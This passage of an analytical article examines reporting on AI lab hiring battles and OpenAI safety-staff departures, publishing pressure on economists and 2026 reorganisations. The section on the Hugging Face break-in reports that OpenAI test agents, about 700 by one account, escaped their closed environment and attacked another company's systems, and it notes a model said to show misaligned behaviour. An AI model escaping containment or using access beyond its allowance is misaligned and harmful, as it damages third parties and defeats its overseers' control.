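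Other reporting is better evidence that the lab was in difficulty. Murphy and her colleagues counted more than half a dozen long-serving employees who had announced their departures within days, including Chaya Nayak, who went to OpenAI. A former insider told them that some new recruits were frustrated by bureaucracy and by having to compete for computing power they had been promised. Meta replied that it believed TBD Lab had more computing power per researcher than anyone else in the industry. Meta had also reorganised its AI teams four times in six months and, in a memo seen by the Financial Times, told managers that hiring was on hold except for critical roles. It described the pause as ordinary budgeting, which it could have been after such a hiring spree.

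Zhao also nearly left. Four people told the Financial Times that within days of joining Meta he threatened to quit and signed paperwork to return to OpenAI, and that Meta gave him the title of chief scientist shortly afterwards. The newspaper credits Wired with first reporting the threat. Meta said that Zhao had been the lab's scientific lead from the start and that it had waited until the team was in place to formalize the title. Both accounts can be true. If the four sources are right, Meta nearly lost its most important scientist in the lab's first weeks, a far more serious loss than the three resignations.

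### OpenAI hires back Murati's cofounders

Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, but it too struggled to keep people. Tulloch, who had refused Meta's reported offer in the summer, joined Meta later that year. On 14 January 2026, Fidji Simo announced that OpenAI had hired two other Thinking Machines cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the lab's team. All three had worked at OpenAI before.

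The companies gave different explanations for Zoph's departure. Murati told staff she had fired Zoph, her chief technology officer, for "unethical conduct", according to a source who spoke to The Information. In public she said only that the company had parted ways with him and that Soumith Chintala would replace him (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026)). Simo said the hires had been in the works for several weeks. She told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. She also told them that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about his ethics.

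Wired's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* set out both versions. It is probably by Maxwell Zeff rather than Schiffer, since it ran in a newsletter that asks readers to send him tips. A source told Wired that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI, and that the company had raised concerns internally about whether he had shared confidential information with competitors. Zoph did not respond to Wired's requests for comment, and both companies declined.

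The two timelines could both be right. Zoph could have told Murati on Monday that he might leave but not where he would go, and she could have fired him on Wednesday without knowing. The public evidence doesn't settle whether she fired him because of his conduct or because he was leaving. Each company had an interest in its own version. A dismissal looks better for a startup than a defection, and OpenAI would rather have won over a talented executive than hired one a competitor had just fired.

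Zoph's dismissal also can't explain why the others left. Another of Wired's sources described a long-running disagreement over "what the company wanted to build". In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that at least two more people were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher had heard complaints about an unclear product direction but said the startup had recently resolved them.

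Kahn and Goldman suggest why a startup with $2 billion can still lose this contest. It can't match the cash that larger companies pay many of their researchers, and its shares may take years to become worth anything, while OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking about going public. It may also struggle to get enough chips for its experiments. Thinking Machines Lab had released only one product, a tool for adapting existing models, and had said little about how it would make money. These factors plausibly explain the whole group's departure, but Kahn and Goldman present them as likely causes, not as reasons that Metz or Schoenholz gave.

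Researchers sometimes move between labs for reasons other than money and computing power. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher, left OpenAI the same month to do research that he said was hard to do there.

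## What did it show about safety staff and unwelcome research?

The business desk's most serious allegation about research at OpenAI came in December 2025, when Maxwell Zeff reported that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two people had left its economic research team partly for that reason. Zeff also reported that senior safety staff had left, but his stories don't show that any of them left in protest. Zeff alone, not Schiffer, wrote every one of these stories that has a confirmed byline.

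OpenAI's best-known safety resignations came before Schiffer joined Wired. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. They had led the company's research on keeping very capable AI under human control. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. Zeff's sources made a similar complaint about the economists' research more than a year later.

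### The economic research team

OpenAI's economists used to belong to a group called AGI Readiness, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly because he found the limits on what he could publish too strict, although he accepted that a company would set some. OpenAI then broke up the group and put the economists under its new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024).

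OpenAI had published potentially alarming work on jobs before. In *GPTs Are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In *OpenAI has become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms*, Zeff cited four people close to the situation who said the company had since grown hesitant about research on AI's negative effects. One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September 2025.

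Zeff's sources said that Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI. Other outlets changed the wording when they repeated this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* reported him as saying that the team was pretty much functioning as the advocacy arm. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report, put a third wording in quotation marks. Gizmodo's version is a much stronger accusation because it implies that the economists had more or less given up rigorous work, while a growing tension implies that they were still doing it but felt pressure to do something else.

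Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered the concerns after Cunningham left, in a message to staff that Zeff obtained. Kwon wrote that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was putting the technology into the world and was not just a research institution, it should build solutions as well as point out problems.

It's reasonable to expect this of a company, but risky to expect it of a research team. An economist who finds that AI is eliminating a type of job may have no idea what to do about it. If the finding can't be published until there is a solution, it may be held back for years, and in the meantime governments and workers can't look for solutions of their own. Kwon's message doesn't show that OpenAI applied such a rule to individual papers, but it does show that the dispute was serious enough for a senior executive to address.

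OpenAI told Wired that it had widened the economic research team's scope since hiring Chatterji. Even if that is true, it hardly answers the allegation, because a team can study more subjects and still publish fewer of its unwelcome results.

The allegation is plausible but not proved. Four sources are a good number for a story of this kind, though on a small team they may not be independent. More importantly, Zeff did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had refused to release, whereas Kylie Robison had seen a draft of the Five Levels paper. Without a draft, an outsider can't tell whether managers were suppressing sound results or rejecting weak ones, and a researcher may honestly mistake a justified rejection for suppression.

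### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI continued to discuss jobs in public. In April 2026 it posted a recording of a talk on the labour market by Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist on the same research team who studies how AI will change work. The talk used data on how people use the company's products. This rules out a ban on the subject, though Zeff's sources had not alleged one.

Usage data alone also can't show whether AI is displacing workers, a limit that happens to suit OpenAI. It can show that accountants ask ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets, but not whether an accounting firm hired fewer graduates as a result, because people who never got the job don't appear in it as accountants. To study displacement, economists have to combine it with payroll records, job advertisements or surveys. A company could therefore publish many accurate papers about usage and rarely find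 bad news.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, may provide another outlet. It has advertised for someone to run an economics lab, and said in the job posting, *Head of Econ Lab*, that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four areas, including jobs and economic impact. A lab outside the company would be further from the people who sell ChatGPT, but it would not be fully independent. Most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, and a finding that led governments to restrict AI could lower its value.

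None of this tests Zeff's story very well, because the published papers are the ones that passed whatever selection took place. Better evidence would be a list of the studies the team began, with the reason each unpublished one was dropped. Failing that, OpenAI could give outside economists its data and let them publish without its approval. If their results were consistently gloomier than OpenAI's own, the four sources would look right.

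### Vallone and Tworek

A week after joining Wired, Zeff reported in *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* (November 2025) that Andrea Vallone was leaving the company. Vallone ran model policy, a safety research team that helped decide how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Zeff wrote that she had told colleagues in October and would leave at the end of the year. OpenAI confirmed her departure and said her team would report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, while it looked for a replacement.

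The timing looked bad for OpenAI because several lawsuits alleged that users had formed unhealthy attachments to ChatGPT, and some claimed that it had contributed to breakdowns or encouraged suicidal thoughts. In an October report led by Vallone's team, OpenAI said that more than a million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, a little over one in a thousand of the more than 800 million people then using ChatGPT weekly. The company said an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses in conversations about mental health by 65 to 80%. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but with so many users, even a low failure rate affects a lot of people.

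Zeff also wrote that the job was difficult because OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be pleasant enough to attract more users without flattering them. When GPT-5 came out in August, many users complained that it was cold. A friendlier chatbot may help the company's business but be worse for users who have come to depend on it.

Zeff gave no reason for Vallone's departure, and she did not respond to his request for comment. In a LinkedIn post she said her research addressed a question with "almost no established precedents", which sounds more proud than critical. She went to Anthropic, where she reports to Leike (The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). People take jobs under former colleagues for many reasons, so her move doesn't necessarily mean she shared his criticisms of OpenAI.

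Jerry Tworek's exit from OpenAI in January 2026 had no obvious connection to safety. Tworek, a vice president of research, had helped create the reasoning models o1 and o3. In *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, Zeff cited sources who said that Tworek left after OpenAI sided with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, in a dispute over the direction of research. The news was one item in a newsletter mostly about AI agents.

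Tworek told his team that some research was hard to do at OpenAI (The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*). He later explained on the podcast Core Memory that he meant risky fundamental research, which he thought OpenAI could no longer do because measures such as user growth took priority (The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*). His account fits Zeff's, though he puts more of the blame on commerce and less on a disagreement with one colleague. Every lab has more ideas than chips to test them on, so some researchers will always be refused resources. They may well think commercial pressure decided the matter, and they may sometimes be right.

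TechBriefly grouped Cunningham, Vallone and Tworek as people who left because of a shift from long-term research towards ChatGPT. The Financial Times report it drew on had ten sources, all current or former employees, so the shift itself is fairly well supported. But the three cases are quite different. Cunningham objected to pressure on his team's research, Tworek wanted to do another kind of research, and Vallone gave no public reason. Gizmodo noted that Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so not all three went "to rivals".

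### The safety teams in 2026

In July 2026 Zeff reported that Heidecke was leaving too, after a reorganisation that merged OpenAI's safety and research teams. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would do Heidecke's job temporarily. The main document, as in the contest over pay a year earlier, was a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. He told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

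In a statement to Zeff, Chen said the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. There is some support for this in OpenAI's history. In 2024 staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune. A separate team that first sees a model in its final weeks can do little except approve it or cause an expensive delay.

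But Chen did not mention that, without separation, a head of safety has to bring objections to a manager who is responsible for research and also wants the model to succeed. Whether the merger made OpenAI safer depends on who can stop a launch and how often they do, and neither the memo nor the statement covered that. Zeff did not report why Heidecke left. He noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 the same week and said that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

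Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, announced that week that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He did not give one specific reason, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarizes Wired's story without naming the story's writer. Achiam had previously led mission alignment, a seven-person team that promoted OpenAI's stated mission inside the company. Platformer, Schiffer's former employer, broke the news that OpenAI had dissolved the team (*OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*).

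By mid-August the list also included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, whose exit the Financial Times reported. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered these departures alongside those of several business executives. One of its sources called the wider turnover a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That explanation makes the people who stayed look good, and nobody has shown that it applies to the safety staff.

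### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

The reorganisation coincided with OpenAI's worst known security incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in a blog post (Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Early coverage described a single agent, but METR's investigation in August found that about 700 had joined the attack.

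Other outlets were first to report much of what followed. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported exclusively that OpenAI was holding back its next model, Astra, because of what it might do in a cyberattack. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios suggested that no frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns before. The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 18 August, Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had also stopped training for two weeks and announced new security rules.

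Axios credits Wired with reporting that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. Axios does not name the writer. The report is not evidence that the reorganisation caused the break-in. To show that, a reporter would need to find a specific check that somebody missed because responsibilities had changed.

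### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal, not Wired, broke the next big story about OpenAI's safety staff. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had parted with three members of its safety team. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its policies and "the trust essential to our work" (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling 'Sensitive Information'*). The Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Neither the Journal nor OpenAI named them.

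OpenAI's statement specifies which rules were broken but doesn't describe the information that was shared. Most people would expect a company to dismiss researchers who passed on details that could help someone steal a model. But many would see the researchers as whistleblowers if they passed on evidence of a danger that OpenAI was keeping quiet, even though the same policy would forbid both. Wright noted that OpenAI had reportedly been less than transparent with the outside auditors who studied the Hugging Face break-in, which makes the second possibility worth taking seriously but doesn't establish it.

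The dismissals also affect what reporters can find out. In his articles on Vallone and Heidecke, Zeff asks current and former staff to contact him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from a non-work phone or computer. After October, OpenAI employees had a new reason to follow that advice or to say nothing.

### Schiffer's own views

Schiffer appears to have said little in public about how dangerous AI is, how governments should regulate it or whether the companies' safety claims should be believed. Her remarks about coding tools on Uncanny Valley in July 2026 did not address safety. She came closest in print when she asked Fidji Simo about OpenAI's mission and its business model in a November 2025 interview, but she did not give her own answer.
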